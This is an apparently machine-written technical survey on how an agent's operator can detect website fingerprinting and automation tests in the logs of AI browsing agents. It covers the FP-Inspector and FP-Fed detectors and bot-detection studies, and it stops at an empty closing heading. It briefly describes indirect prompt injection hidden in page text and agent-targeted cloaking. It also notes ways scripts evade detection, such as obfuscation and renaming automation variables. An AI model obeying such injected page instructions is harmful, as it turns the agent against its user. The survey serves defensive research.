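# Detecting known fingerprinting techniques in the interaction traces of web-browsing agents

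## Browsing agents, fingerprinting and the records each side keeps

A browsing agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a user's task, such as booking a flight. Fingerprinting means identifying a visitor, or the type of visitor, from a combination of observable properties or behaviour. Sites fingerprinted people's browsers long before agents arrived, often to recognise returning visitors. With agents, the aim is usually to tell whether a visitor is a person, a conventional bot or an AI agent, and if it is an AI agent, which agent or model. Experiments in 2026 showed that sites can often tell, and security researchers have shown that a hostile site can then serve the agent an attack that no person sees. Whether the agent's operator can notice any of this depends on the records the visit leaves.

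### One visit, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy wired headphones for under $50 from a particular shop. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the code around the model. The harness gives the model a view of the page and carries out its decisions (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*).

The harness sends the browser to the shop's address. The browser opens an encrypted connection, requests the page and receives its HTML, the markup that describes the page's text and controls. While building the page, the browser also fetches images and scripts and runs the scripts. Some scripts come from the shop and others from third parties that supply advertising, payment forms, visitor statistics or fraud checks. These scripts can read properties of the browser and register to receive every later click and keystroke on the page.

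All of this happens before the model reads any of the page. The shop's server has already received the connection and the request, and could have used them to select which page to send.

The harness gives the model the task and a description of the page. The model returns an instruction to type "wired headphones" into the search field. The harness carries it out, the browser notifies any script that listens for typing, and the shop sends back a page of results. The harness then captures the new page and the model chooses the next action. This repeats as the agent sets a price filter, opens a product and adds it to the cart. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of observing, deciding and acting, which ends when the agent has completed the task, can make no more progress or decides to stop.

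Jiang and colleagues point out that a browsing agent's model can take seconds to make a decision while scripts, timers and late advertisements keep changing the page, so a click meant for a button may land on an advertisement that has since covered it. A script on the page can also time this delay, so it matters for fingerprinting too.

### How the model reads a page and acts on it

Harnesses present pages to models in several ways. The most direct is a screenshot, from which the model picks the coordinates of its next click. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide to computer use, the model responds to a search task with a left click at x = 405, y = 157, followed by the text to type. The developer's application carries out both actions and returns a new screenshot.

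Other harnesses pass on the page's structure as text, usually from the DOM (document object model), the tree of elements that the browser builds from the HTML. This text can be very long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of an agent company, shows a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. In the accessibility tree, a compact description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, the same field takes two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number. *Snapshots*, from the documentation for the widely used browser automation framework Playwright, gives an example in which a text box has the reference e5 and the model asks the harness to type into e5. The reference stays valid only until the page changes.

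Vardanyan reports that models working from screenshots often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel day cells of a date picker, while the accessibility tree can leave out the purpose of a button that the site's developers never labelled. Many harnesses therefore combine the two.

The choice of view also affects what the agent can read and which of its actions the site can observe. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to reach a button lower on the page, whereas one that reads the page's structure may find the button at once. The structural view may also contain text that is not visible on the screen. This hidden text can carry an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions placed in content the agent reads and intended to override its user's task.

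Most harnesses act by calling tools. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes these tools as wrappers around either an automation framework such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the debugging interface through which an outside program can control Chrome. In browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, the harness acts from inside the browser instead. A tool may operate on a named element or move the pointer to a position. Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds position-based tools for elements missing from the accessibility tree.

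A model can also write code that drives the browser, which OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. One piece of code can contain several actions, loops and conditions, so a burst of five clicks in the log may come from a single decision by the model.

### Four layers that a site can observe

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) orders the technical signals by how soon a site can obtain them. Behavioural signals come after these because they take time to accumulate.

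The earliest layer is the network connection. The visitor's IP address roughly indicates whether the connection comes from a data centre or a home. An agent in the cloud may connect from a data centre, while one on the user's own laptop ordinarily shares the user's address. The browser then starts the handshake of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, by sending an unencrypted message called the ClientHello. This message lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and extensions that the browser supports. Its contents and their order depend on the software, so they help to identify it. Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* describes two common schemes for condensing the message into a short identifier that stays stable across destination addresses and ports. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* breaks down one JA4 identifier, which contains "h2", for the HTTP/2 protocol, and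 8daaf6152771, a code computed from the sorted list of encryption methods. Such an identifier describes only the networking software, so it cannot on its own distinguish a person's Chrome from the same Chrome under an agent's control.

The next layer is the HTTP headers sent with every request. They include preferred languages and the user-agent string, in which a browser or bot reports its name and version. Current browsers also send fields that show whether a request was made to open a page or to load an image inside one. A site can read these values and check whether they agree. For example, a request that names Edge in one header and headless Chrome (Chrome running without a visible window) in another is worth investigating.

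Once the page loads, its scripts can read browser properties such as screen size, time zone, fonts, plugins and the way the browser draws a test image. Wang and colleagues collected such properties with FingerprintJS, a widely used open-source library.

The last layer is behaviour, meaning clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, pointer movement and the time between them. Kang and colleagues recorded it with a small script that sampled pointer movement at most once every 16 milliseconds. The script held the events in memory and normally sent them when the visitor left or hid the page, so that it would not add requests during the visit.

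At each of these layers, a site can fingerprint visitors passively or actively. Passive fingerprinting only records what the visitor sends or does anyway. An active probe is a page element, script or piece of text that someone has placed to draw out a revealing response, such as a script that makes the browser draw an image and reads back the pixels. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), a guidance note from the web's main standards body, defines "passive" more narrowly, excluding any technique that runs code on the visitor's machine. A script that only listens for clicks is therefore passive in the broader sense but active in the W3C's. The narrower definition is useful because code that runs in the visitor's browser can potentially be detected there, while analysis on the site's server cannot.

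Once a site has classified a visitor, it may use cloaking, which means serving different content at the same address depending on who the visitor appears to be. Agent-targeted cloaking serves different content to AI agents.

### Two records of the same visit

The site-side trace consists of the requests the shop can record as they arrive and any events its scripts report from the page. Different programs produce these parts, so combining them takes some work. Fayolle and colleagues matched browser properties to server logs by address, user-agent string, cookie and time, then matched the logs to network packets. They did this on honey websites, which researchers build and instrument to record how visitors behave. Wang and colleagues also built a honey website and gave every visitor a private copy of it at a random ten-character path, so they knew for certain which agent had produced each trace.

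The agent-side log is what the agent's operator can record, much of it without a special browser. According to Playwright's *Tracing*, the framework can save each action with the state of the page before and after it, along with screenshots, network requests and responses, console messages and timing. The harness can add the model's inputs and outputs.

A standard recording of this sort does not list the browser functions that a page's scripts called. The operator has to instrument the browser to record those calls. OpenWPM is a tool for measuring how websites behave, and its *JS Instrument technical documentation* explains the usual method, which is to wrap each browser function of interest, log every call, and forward the call to the original function so that the page keeps working. OpenWPM's *Schema Documentation* lists the fields of the resulting script execution trace, including the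 script's address, the function or property it used, the arguments and the value.

For the headphone purchase, the two records would contain roughly the following.

| Moment | Site-side trace | Agent-side log |
|---|---|---|
| Browser connects | IP address, ClientHello | Address visited, time |
| Browser requests the page | Path, headers and their order | The request and the page received |
| Scripts run | Property values that the scripts send back | Script files and outgoing data; with instrumentation, each logged call |
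| Model reads the page | A pause | Snapshot or screenshot, and the model's output |
| Agent searches | Input events, their timing, the search request | Action, target element, text, resulting page |
| Agent fills the cart | Clicks, scrolling, pointer path, cart request | Actions, requests, resulting page |

The shop does not see the user's instruction or the model's output, so it has to infer the agent from outside. The operator sees both but has no access to the shop's server. An operator who captures network packets also has the ClientHello, but that packet looks the same whether or not the server computes a fingerprint from it.

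The detector discussed here belongs to the agent's operator and works on the agent-side log. It compares the log with signatures of known techniques, which are fixed descriptions such as a script's address, a sequence of function calls or a phrase. A site's bot detector does the reverse, using the site-side trace to try to recognise the agent.

### When fingerprinting is adversarial

Legitimate sites also use these techniques. W3C calls browser fingerprinting a threat to privacy but notes that it can serve as a security measure, for example to authenticate a user. Shops have ordinary reasons to look for automation. Wang and colleagues list abuses including scalping, large-scale scraping and credential stuffing, in which bots try out stolen passwords in bulk. Publishers may want accurate visitor statistics, or a way to bill AI companies for access. A fraud-prevention script and a script that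 picks out agents for attack could read the same properties in the same order.

Fingerprinting is adversarial when whoever carries it out uses the result, or intends to use it, against the agent's user, for instance to feed the agent false information or hidden instructions. A list of function calls does not reveal this purpose. An operator who finds a known technique in the log therefore needs further evidence to call it an attack, such as a page that changes in a way that harms the user once the site has classified the visitor.

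Some cases are hard to classify even with that evidence. Fayolle and colleagues mention AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time and computing power. Site owners use it to defend against scrapers, but a shopper whose agent strays into the decoys also loses time and computing power.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose an operator runs the detector on the logs of 1,000 page visits, and 50 of those pages used a known fingerprinting technique. The detector flags 60 visits, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, and misses 10 of the 50.

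Precision is the share of flagged visits that involved fingerprinting, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of fingerprinting pages that the detector caught, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. It is high only if both are high. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless visits that the detector flagged, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%.

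When a technique is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If only 5 of the 1,000 pages used the technique, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the detector would catch 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms. Precision would fall to 16%, and the operator would spend most of the time on harmless pages.

Researchers apply the same measures to a site's bot detector, where a correct flag means the detector recognised an agent, not a fingerprinting page. The operator can judge from a high score how exposed the agent is, but not how many fingerprinting attempts the agent-side log would reveal.

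## Recognising fingerprinting scripts by what they execute, 2013 to 2023

Researchers learned to detect fingerprinting scripts years before browsing agents existed, because they wanted to know which sites were tracking people. Their methods rely largely on the script execution trace. An agent's operator can also record this trace, so these methods are the obvious model for a detector in an agent's browser.

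### Blocklists and the first behavioural rules

The simplest detector is a blocklist, a list of addresses known to serve tracking scripts. Englehardt and Narayanan (2016), in *Online Tracking*, describe two popular ones, EasyList and EasyPrivacy, as sets of text patterns that privacy tools compare with the address of everything a page loads. An operator could run the same comparison on an ordinary log of network requests, without instrumenting the browser.

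Englehardt and Narayanan found that these lists miss many trackers, especially new ones, because someone has to discover a script before listing it. Iqbal, Englehardt and Shafiq add in *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020) that blocking by address works poorly when a site serves the script from its own domain or from a delivery network that also carries harmless files.

Acar, Juarez and colleagues (2013), in *FPDetective*, looked for fingerprinting behaviour, starting with font probing. A script writes the same text in one font after another and measures its width and height. If the computer lacks a font, the browser falls back on a default one, and the text has the default's size. Installed fonts vary a good deal between computers, and few pages have any other reason to try dozens of them. Acar and colleagues therefore treated any page whose scripts loaded more than 30 fonts as a candidate,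 then studied the scripts by hand. To count as fingerprinting, a script also had to list the browser's plugins or supported file types, read screen and browser properties, and send the results to a remote server.

"FPDetective: Dusting the Web for Fingerprinters" (2013) reports a crawl of the homepages of the million most popular sites, which found 13 font-probing scripts on 404 of them. One script tried 503 fonts. Another inserted itself into the page, collected the fingerprint and deleted itself. The snapshot of the finished page that an agent's harness takes for its model would show no sign of that script, but a log of executed calls would.

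The two teams recorded those calls in different ways. Acar and colleagues modified the browser's rendering engine, partly so that scripts could not bypass the logging. Their modified Chromium ran about 4% slower than the standard version in a benchmark. Such changes need redoing as the browser evolves, so Englehardt and Narayanan built OpenWPM's instrumentation as a Firefox extension that wraps browser functions. Monitoring a new function this way takes only a few lines of code. To find out which script made a call, the wrapper raises an error and reads the resulting stack trace, the browser's record of which function called which. This worked for 99.9% of the script files they encountered. One exception involves `eval`, the JavaScript function that runs text as code. If one script passes text to another script's `eval`, the calls appear under the second script's address.

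A hostile script could disable the wrappers before fingerprinting the visitor, but it would have to make recognisable calls to do so, which the instrumentation would record. In the crawl of a million sites, 47 scripts made such calls, all for harmless reasons.

Englehardt and Narayanan also compared OpenWPM on 100 popular sites with PhantomJS, a stripped-down browser common in earlier studies. PhantomJS loaded about 30% fewer HTML files, largely because many sites did not serve it advertisements. Weibo redirected PhantomJS to a different landing page even when its user-agent string named Firefox. The choice of browser therefore affects which scripts a detector can examine.

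### The canvas rule applied to a trace

In canvas fingerprinting, a script draws text on a canvas, an area of the page that scripts can draw on, and reads back the image. The same instructions produce images that differ by a few pixels between machines with different graphics hardware, operating systems or fonts. According to Sophos' *Massive new study lifts the lid on top websites tracking secrets* (2016), Englehardt and Narayanan found the technique on 14,371 sites in their crawl. PPC Land's *Explaining canvas fingerprinting* gives the rates as 1.6% of all sites crawled and 5.1% of the top 1,000.

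Iqbal and colleagues published a slightly modified version of the 2016 rule for detecting it. A script matches if all three of these conditions hold:

1. It writes text on the canvas with `fillText` or `strokeText`, and sets a style with `fillStyle` or `strokeStyle`.
2. It calls `toDataURL` to extract the image.
3. It does not call `save`, `restore` or `addEventListener` on the canvas.

The third condition is there to exclude ordinary drawing code, which often saves and restores its settings or responds to clicks. Here is a constructed trace from the headphone shop:

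| Call | Script | Function or property | Argument or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cdn.example/a.js | `fillStyle` | orange |
| 2 | cdn.example/a.js | `fillText` | "Sphinx 42" |
| 3 | shop.example/chart.js | `save` | none |
| 4 | shop.example/chart.js | `fillStyle` | black |
| 5 | shop.example/chart.js | `fillText` | "Price history" |
| 6 | shop.example/chart.js | `restore` | none |
| 7 | cdn.example/a.js | `toDataURL` | returns an image |
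| 8 | shop.example/card.js | `fillStyle` | red |
| 9 | shop.example/card.js | `fillText` | "Happy birthday" |
| 10 | shop.example/card.js | `toDataURL` | returns an image |

The detector first groups the calls by script. The script a.js meets the first condition with calls 1 and 2 and the second with call 7, and it makes none of the excluded calls, so it matches. The chart script never extracts an image and also calls `save` and `restore`, so it does not match. The last script, card.js, harmlessly lets customers design a gift card and stores the result as a picture, but it meets all three conditions, so the detector raises a false alarm. Adding a single call to `save` to a.js would cause the detector to miss it, even though the script would still collect the same image.

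Iqbal and colleagues list rules for three other techniques:

- **Canvas font probing:** the script sets more than 20 different fonts on a canvas and measures text more than 20 times.
- **WebRTC**, the browser's system for direct connections such as video calls: the script starts to set up a connection, then reads the connection details, which can include the machine's network addresses.
- **Audio:** the script uses any one of five sound-processing features, such as `createOscillator`. This rule is loose as written, and an online synthesiser would match it.

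Under the four rules, a script that only reads browser or screen properties does not count as fingerprinting. Iqbal and colleagues left such scripts out because harmless scripts routinely read these properties too. For instance, an advertising script may read the screen size to check that an advertisement was visible.

### FP-Inspector: learning from code and traces

Hand-written rules have to be narrow to avoid false alarms, and someone has to keep revising them. Iqbal and colleagues built FP-Inspector to learn the patterns from examples instead. It examines both a script's code without running it (static analysis) and the trace the script leaves when it runs (dynamic analysis).

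The first step was to crawl the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites and a random 10,000 from the next 90,000, using an extended version of OpenWPM. The crawler scrolled, moved the mouse at random and triggered events that scripts were listening for. It saved the text of every script, including scripts written directly into the HTML, along with the calls they made. The crawl reached 17,629 sites and recorded 153,354 distinct executed scripts.

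In its static analysis, FP-Inspector turns each script into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure and discards spacing, comments and style. If a script contains packed code that it would run through `eval`, FP-Inspector first opens the script in an instrumented browser to obtain the unpacked version. It then extracts pairs of connected elements in the tree that involve a browser function. A loop that contains `measureText`, for example, is typical of font probing. Each pair becomes a feature with the value 1 if the script contains it and 0 otherwise. The crawl produced 47,717 such pairs, of which Iqbal and colleagues kept the 1,000 most informative.

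The dynamic features come from the trace and include how often the script used each browser function, along with properties of the arguments and return values. For a call to `fillText`, FP-Inspector stores the length of the text rather than the text itself, so the classifier does not depend on a particular test phrase. Iqbal and colleagues again kept the best 1,000 features.

FP-Inspector uses two decision trees, one trained on static features and the other on dynamic features. A decision tree classifies a script through a series of tests on its features, each chosen during training to best separate the two classes. FP-Inspector labels a script as fingerprinting if either tree does, so the static tree can catch code that never ran during the visit and the dynamic tree can catch code that is unreadable.

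The training labels came from the four rules. Iqbal and colleagues then manually checked the scripts on which the rules and the classifier disagreed, corrected the labels and retrained. They did this three times for each model. They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
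|---|---|---|
| Static | 85.5% | 92.7% |
| Dynamic | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Combined | 93.8% | 93.1% |

Iqbal and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 99.9%, but only about 0.6% of the scripts that ran were fingerprinting, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 99.4%. Precision and recall are more informative. However, nobody checked the scripts that neither the rules nor the classifier flagged, so any fingerprinting among them counts as a correct rejection, and true recall may be lower than reported.

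The combined classifier flagged 1,178 scripts, 26% more than the 935 the rules had found. Some of the scripts the rules missed were dormant, meaning they defined fingerprinting functions for other code on the page to call later. Others departed slightly from the expected pattern. For example, a script from the travel company Ctrip drew a test image and extracted it, but the canvas rule missed the script because it also called `save` and `restore`.

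The classifier wrongly flagged some harmless scripts that drew charts or animations and otherwise interacted little with the page. It also missed some fingerprinting scripts on login pages that combined font probing with ordinary login code.

Iqbal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, searching for copies of known code. They compared scripts with every version of fingerprintjs2, a popular open-source fingerprinting library. At the best threshold, the comparison caught 69% of fingerprinting scripts and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Half the scripts in the test set were fingerprinting scripts, compared with only 0.6% in the crawl. With the crawl's proportion and the same detection rates, about 93% of alarms would be false. The comparison missed some scripts because sites had shortened the library, disguised it, taken parts of it or rewritten it, and it flagged harmless scripts because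 they shared many of the library's ordinary functions.

Iqbal and colleagues extended the crawl to the top 100,000 sites and found fingerprinting on 10.18% of them, and on 30.60% of the top 1,000. Three of the five most common providers specialised in checking that real people were viewing advertisements. An operator who ran this detector on an agent's traffic could therefore expect frequent alarms from popular sites, but most of those alarms would probably be unrelated to attacks on agents.

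### Obfuscated scripts

Obfuscation makes code hard to read without changing what it does. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Ngan, Konkialla and Shafiq (2022) tested whether it would defeat FP-Inspector. They collected scripts from 1,000 sites, obfuscated them with four publicly available tools and reloaded the pages through a proxy that replaced each original script with its obfuscated version. They then compared FP-Inspector's classifications of the two versions, counting a miss when it flagged the original but not the obfuscated copy.

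| Tool | Static misses | Dynamic misses | Combined misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeautifyTools | 100% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| DaftLogic | 100% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Google Closure Compiler | 0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| javascript-obfuscator, default | 2.4% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| javascript-obfuscator, low | 4.9% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| javascript-obfuscator, medium | 9.8% | 0% | 2.0% |
| javascript-obfuscator, high | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0% |

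Static analysis failed completely on scripts obfuscated with BeautifyTools and DaftLogic. Both tools turn the whole script into a string and run it through `eval`, which leaves almost no structure to analyse. In one example the syntax tree shrank from 637 elements to 93. FP-Inspector's original design unpacked such code first. Ngan and colleagues do not mention that step when describing their static analysis, and if they skipped it, that could explain the failure. Dynamic analysis still worked because an obfuscated script has to call the same browser functions to collect a fingerprint.

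For these two tools, the combined detector missed more than dynamic analysis alone. Ngan and colleagues do not explain how this could happen if either verdict is enough to flag a script. The likely reason is that the combined figure also covers scripts that only static analysis had caught in their original form, and `eval` hid those scripts from static analysis.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because the test set was evidently much smaller than the full collection of 21,617 scripts. Fingerprinting scripts made up 2.5% of that collection, but they must have made up 6.3% of the test for the two `eval` tools, since static analysis missed all of them, raised no false alarms and was still 93.7% accurate. The percentages in the table would all fit a test with between 40 and 50 fingerprinting scripts, in which case 2.3% is one script and 6.8% is three. Some misses may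 also have causes other than obfuscation, since pages often load different content from one visit to the next.

### Training from many browsers

Crawlers reach only part of the web because they rarely log in and many sites block them. Traces from real users' browsers would be better training data, but they reveal what people read and buy. In *FP-Fed*, Annamalai, Bilogrevic and De Cristofaro (2023) proposed a way to train a detector across many browsers without collecting their traces.

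FP-Fed uses federated learning. While its user browses, each browser records script calls and labels the scripts with FP-Inspector's four rules. A central server sends a shared model to some of the browsers. Each one adjusts the model to its own data and returns only the adjustments, which the server averages into a new shared model. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving. The model is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Annamalai and colleagues used only dynamic features, citing Ngan and colleagues.

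Adjustments can still leak something about the data behind them, so the server also adds random noise. The aim is differential privacy, which puts a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, d and d′ are datasets that differ only in whether they include one participant's records, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, at ε = 1 a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, which is a weak guarantee.

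Annamalai and colleagues simulated the system by dividing training data among simulated participants. The data came from a Chrome crawl of 18,300 sites, which collected 181,633 scripts, of which the rules labelled 752 as fingerprinting. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Models trained by a single participant scored 0.78 on average. With a million participants and no noise, the score was 0.97, the same as for a model trained on all the data in one place. With noise, it fell to 0.94 at ε = 10 and to 0.86 at ε = 1, which gives stronger privacy. With only 10,000 participants, the score at ε = 1 was 0.61.

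These scores measure agreement with the rules, so a model that found fingerprinting the rules had missed would lose points for it.

Two other results are more relevant to agents. Annamalai and colleagues tried a simpler detector that only counted calls to browser functions, but it was not reliable no matter how many counts they included. Adding 40 well-chosen features to a basic set of 109 counts raised the score above 0.8 even at ε = 1. Of those 40 features, 23 depended on the functions' arguments or return values.

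They also visited the top 300 web domains by hand, excluding adult sites and domains without a website. They logged in where they could, solved CAPTCHAs and accepted cookies. They encountered 220 fingerprinting scripts, compared with 54 for a basic crawler on the same sites and 43 for a crawler disguised as a person's browser. An agent that signs in and buys something behaves more like the manual visitor than like a crawler, so crawls probably understate how much fingerprinting it encounters.

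### Matching the image instead of the code

If a canvas script's code changes but it still draws the same test image, that image can serve as a signature. *ML-CB* (2021) trained classifiers on canvas images together with source code and describes them as more robust to obfuscation, "though not perfect". Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) traced the customers of widely used fingerprinting services by grouping sites whose scripts drew identical test images. They found canvas fingerprinting on 12.7% of the top 20,000 sites.

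An operator could do the same with the values that `toDataURL` returns. Because the image depends on the machine, the operator would first have to run known fingerprinting scripts on the agent's setup and store the resulting images.

The 12.7% figure shows that the canvas technique was still common in 2025, but not how well a detector would perform on today's scripts. FP-Inspector's precision and recall were measured on the web of around 2020, and FP-Fed's 2023 labels still rely on rules for four techniques that researchers were already measuring in 2016.

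### Running a detector in an agent's browser

None of these studies tested a detector in an AI agent's browser, but they indicate that an operator would mainly need a browser that records the script execution trace. Logging has to start before the page's first script runs and continue throughout the visit, since some code may stay dormant until a click or a login. The operator should also save each script as it arrives over the network, because a script can remove itself from the page.

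Wrapping browser functions, as OpenWPM does, is the easiest way to log calls, but it can reveal the agent. Iqbal and colleagues found fingerprinting scripts that checked whether standard functions such as `setTimeout` had been replaced. Logging inside the browser's own code, as Acar and colleagues did, is harder for scripts to detect but takes more maintenance.

The classifier needs examples from the same kind of browser as the agent's. OpenWPM drives Firefox, whereas many agents use Chrome. When Annamalai and colleagues applied FP-Inspector's instrumentation to Chrome, they detected scripts using 75 additional functions. The four rules can provide a first set of labels, but someone has to correct them and update them as scripts change. An operator with many users' logs also faces the privacy problem that FP-Fed addresses. Computing power is a smaller concern. A prototype extension that collected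 FP-Fed's data lowered a standard page-performance score by an average of 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Recording a match is safer than blocking the script automatically. Iqbal and colleagues tested countermeasures on 61 sites chosen because they were likely to break. Blocking requests to the domains that served fingerprinting scripts broke something on half of them. Restricting only what those scripts could read still broke 30%, and the registration page of Freelancer.com came up blank, so an agent with this protection could not have opened an account there.

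Even a well-maintained detector of this kind cannot observe the decisions a site makes on its server. It also misses scripts that only read browser properties, though a single property can be enough to reveal that a program is controlling the browser.

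## Tests for automated browsers and how to spot them, 2019 to 2026

A browser controlled by a program differs from an ordinary one in a few known ways, and many sites test for those differences directly. The four rules for fingerprinting scripts do not cover these tests, so an operator needs separate signatures to detect them.

### What the tests examine

The simplest test reads `navigator.webdriver`. The web's standard for browser automation specifies that browsers set this property to true while a program controls them, so that sites can detect the automation. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) notes that it is true in every browser that Playwright controls, whether or not the browser shows a window. An agent that works inside the user's own browser may leave it false. In an instrumented browser, the test leaves one entry in the script execution trace.

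Some automation frameworks also leave their own objects in the page. *Fingerprint surface-based detection of web bot detectors* (Jonker, Krumnow and Vlot, 2019) described one from ChromeDriver, the program through which the Selenium framework controls Chrome. ChromeDriver added a document variable with a name beginning with `$cdc_`. Ordinary Chrome has no such variable, so a script can detect ChromeDriver by checking whether the name exists. This check is easy to miss because wrappers like OpenWPM's record the use of existing functions, and looking for an absent object uses none of them. To record the check, the operator has to set a trap at each known name that otherwise behaves as if nothing were there.

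Other tests detect the debugging protocol through which many harnesses control Chrome. When a program subscribes to a page's console messages, the browser may read the properties of any logged object in order to describe it. A script can test for this by logging an object with a property that runs code when read. If the code runs, a program is probably subscribed to the console messages. Whether the test works depends on the browser's version. The test leaves an odd console message, which even a standard recording can keep.

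Web pages can sometimes detect agents that run as browser extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, by trying to load the extension's files. An extension may make some files, such as icons, available to web pages. If a script knows the extension's identifier and successfully loads one of these files, the visitor has the extension. Each attempt is a request to an address beginning with `chrome-extension://`, and a shop's page has little other reason to make such a request.

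Missing or inconsistent values can also reveal an automated browser. Jonker and colleagues compared Chrome 64 in ordinary use with the same version running without a window under Selenium. The automated browser had no plugins, no supported file types, a screen of 640 by 480 pixels and inconsistent language settings. Any of these can occur in a person's browser, so they are only hints of automation. Tests for them are also hard to spot in a log. The log shows a script reading common properties, as harmless scripts do, but it doesn't show the comparison, which takes place in the script's own code or on a server.

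The last kind of test checks whether a visitor's TLS and HTTP behaviour matches the browser it claims to be. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Chrome operated by a person and connecting over TCP offered 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions in its ClientHello. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent named Chrome 141 in its user-agent string but offered 28 encryption methods and 12 extensions. The server makes this comparison, so it leaves no sign in the agent-side log.

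### Jonker and colleagues: patterns from a commercial detector

Jonker and colleagues began with a site that blocked Selenium but admitted a person using the same browser. They decoded by hand two of the site's scripts, which came from Distil Networks, a bot-detection company. One script recorded clicks, key presses and movements, checked for objects left by automation, and collected the names of everything attached to the page's `window` and `document` objects. It could also insert code supplied by the server, and in their test this code added a CAPTCHA.

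In a small experiment, Jonker and colleagues changed only the name of the `$cdc_` variable in a copy of ChromeDriver. One site flagged the standard ChromeDriver on every visit after the first, but flagged none of 30 visits with the altered copy.

To look for other detectors, they worked out the "fingerprint surface" of 14 bots, which is the set of properties that distinguish a bot from ordinary browsers with the same rendering engine. If they compared across engines, every difference between Firefox and Chrome would count. They argue that an ordinary page has no use for a property that only a bot has, so a script that checks for it must be testing for that bot.

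They turned these properties into text patterns, added others from Distil's script and from detectors they found in trial runs, and searched the scripts on the front pages of the million most popular sites. The scanner first decoded one common form of disguised text. It found matches on 127,799 sites, or 12.8%. Jonker and colleagues then read matching scripts to see how often each pattern was wrong:

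| Pattern | Sites | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| `PhantomJS` | 115,940 | 1% |
| `HeadlessChrome` | 10,279 | 0% |
| `webdriver`, three forms | 8,512 | 1% |
| `selenium` | 636 | 36% |
| `$wdc` | 47 | 43% |

Most sites matched only one pattern, nearly always the name PhantomJS. Jonker and colleagues inferred from this that simple checks for PhantomJS were common and more thorough client-side detection was rare. They did not look for detectors that the patterns missed. The search could not find scripts that other scripts load, and a match in a script's text does not show that the code ran.

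### Gundelach and colleagues: recording the tests as they run

Gundelach and colleagues recorded what scripts did instead of searching their text. They wrapped the browser's `window` object in a JavaScript proxy before any of a page's own scripts ran. A proxy intercepts every attempt to use an object, so they did not have to choose in advance which functions to monitor. They also replaced some built-in functions that a proxy could not cover, and set traps at the names of objects that automation frameworks are known to leave behind.

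They also compiled 132 properties that might indicate a test, from earlier research and from tools that conceal automation, and sorted them into three tiers. Tier 1 properties have no use except to detect automation. Tier 2 properties are strong indicators with other uses, such as the list of plugins. Tier 3 covers general fingerprinting properties such as `navigator.userAgent`. Here is a constructed trace from the headphone shop:

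| Entry | Script | Operation | Property | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shop.example/menu.js | read | `navigator.userAgent` | names Chrome | 3 |
| 2 | guard.example/b.js | read | `navigator.webdriver` | true | 1 |
| 3 | guard.example/b.js | check | `window._selenium` | absent | 1 |
| 4 | guard.example/b.js | read | `navigator.plugins` | empty list | 2 |
| 5 | guard.example/b.js | read | `navigator.userAgent` | names Chrome | 3 |

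Entries 2 and 3 show that b.js tests for automation, which makes it more likely that entries 4 and 5 belong to the same test. The menu script also reads the user-agent string, but it has no Tier 1 entries, so there is no reason to flag it.

In February and March 2026, Gundelach and colleagues visited the front pages of the 10,000 most popular sites with Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a window. Of the 7,944 sites that yielded usable traces, 34% read `navigator.webdriver` and 46% used at least one Tier 1 property. They grouped the Tier 1 properties by the technology that each one reveals:

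| Technology | Sites testing for it |
|---|---|
| WebDriver API | 43% |
| PhantomJS | 32% |
| NightmareJS | 31% |
| WebDriver protocol | 29% |
| Selenium | 28% |
| Chrome DevTools | 21% |
| Awesomium | 20% |
| ChromeDriver | 8% |

Detection scripts still check for PhantomJS and NightmareJS, which are discontinued, so developers apparently add new checks without removing old ones. Operators can therefore still use signatures for obsolete tools to identify current detectors. The rise from 12.8% in 2019 to 46% cannot be used to measure growth, because Jonker and colleagues searched script text on a million sites, while Gundelach and colleagues recorded running code on the 10,000 most popular.

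The same scripts often combine automation tests with general fingerprinting. On 303 sites that blocked even browsers with a window, Cloudflare's scripts tried an average of 13 of the traps and used all eight fingerprinting categories that Gundelach and colleagues tracked. Scripts from DataDome, another bot-detection company, tried four traps and used six categories.

A script can detect the proxies, as it can detect OpenWPM's wrappers, and may then behave differently. Gundelach and colleagues also could not record tests that run on the server, so their figures are minimums.

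### Carrying a test and acting on it

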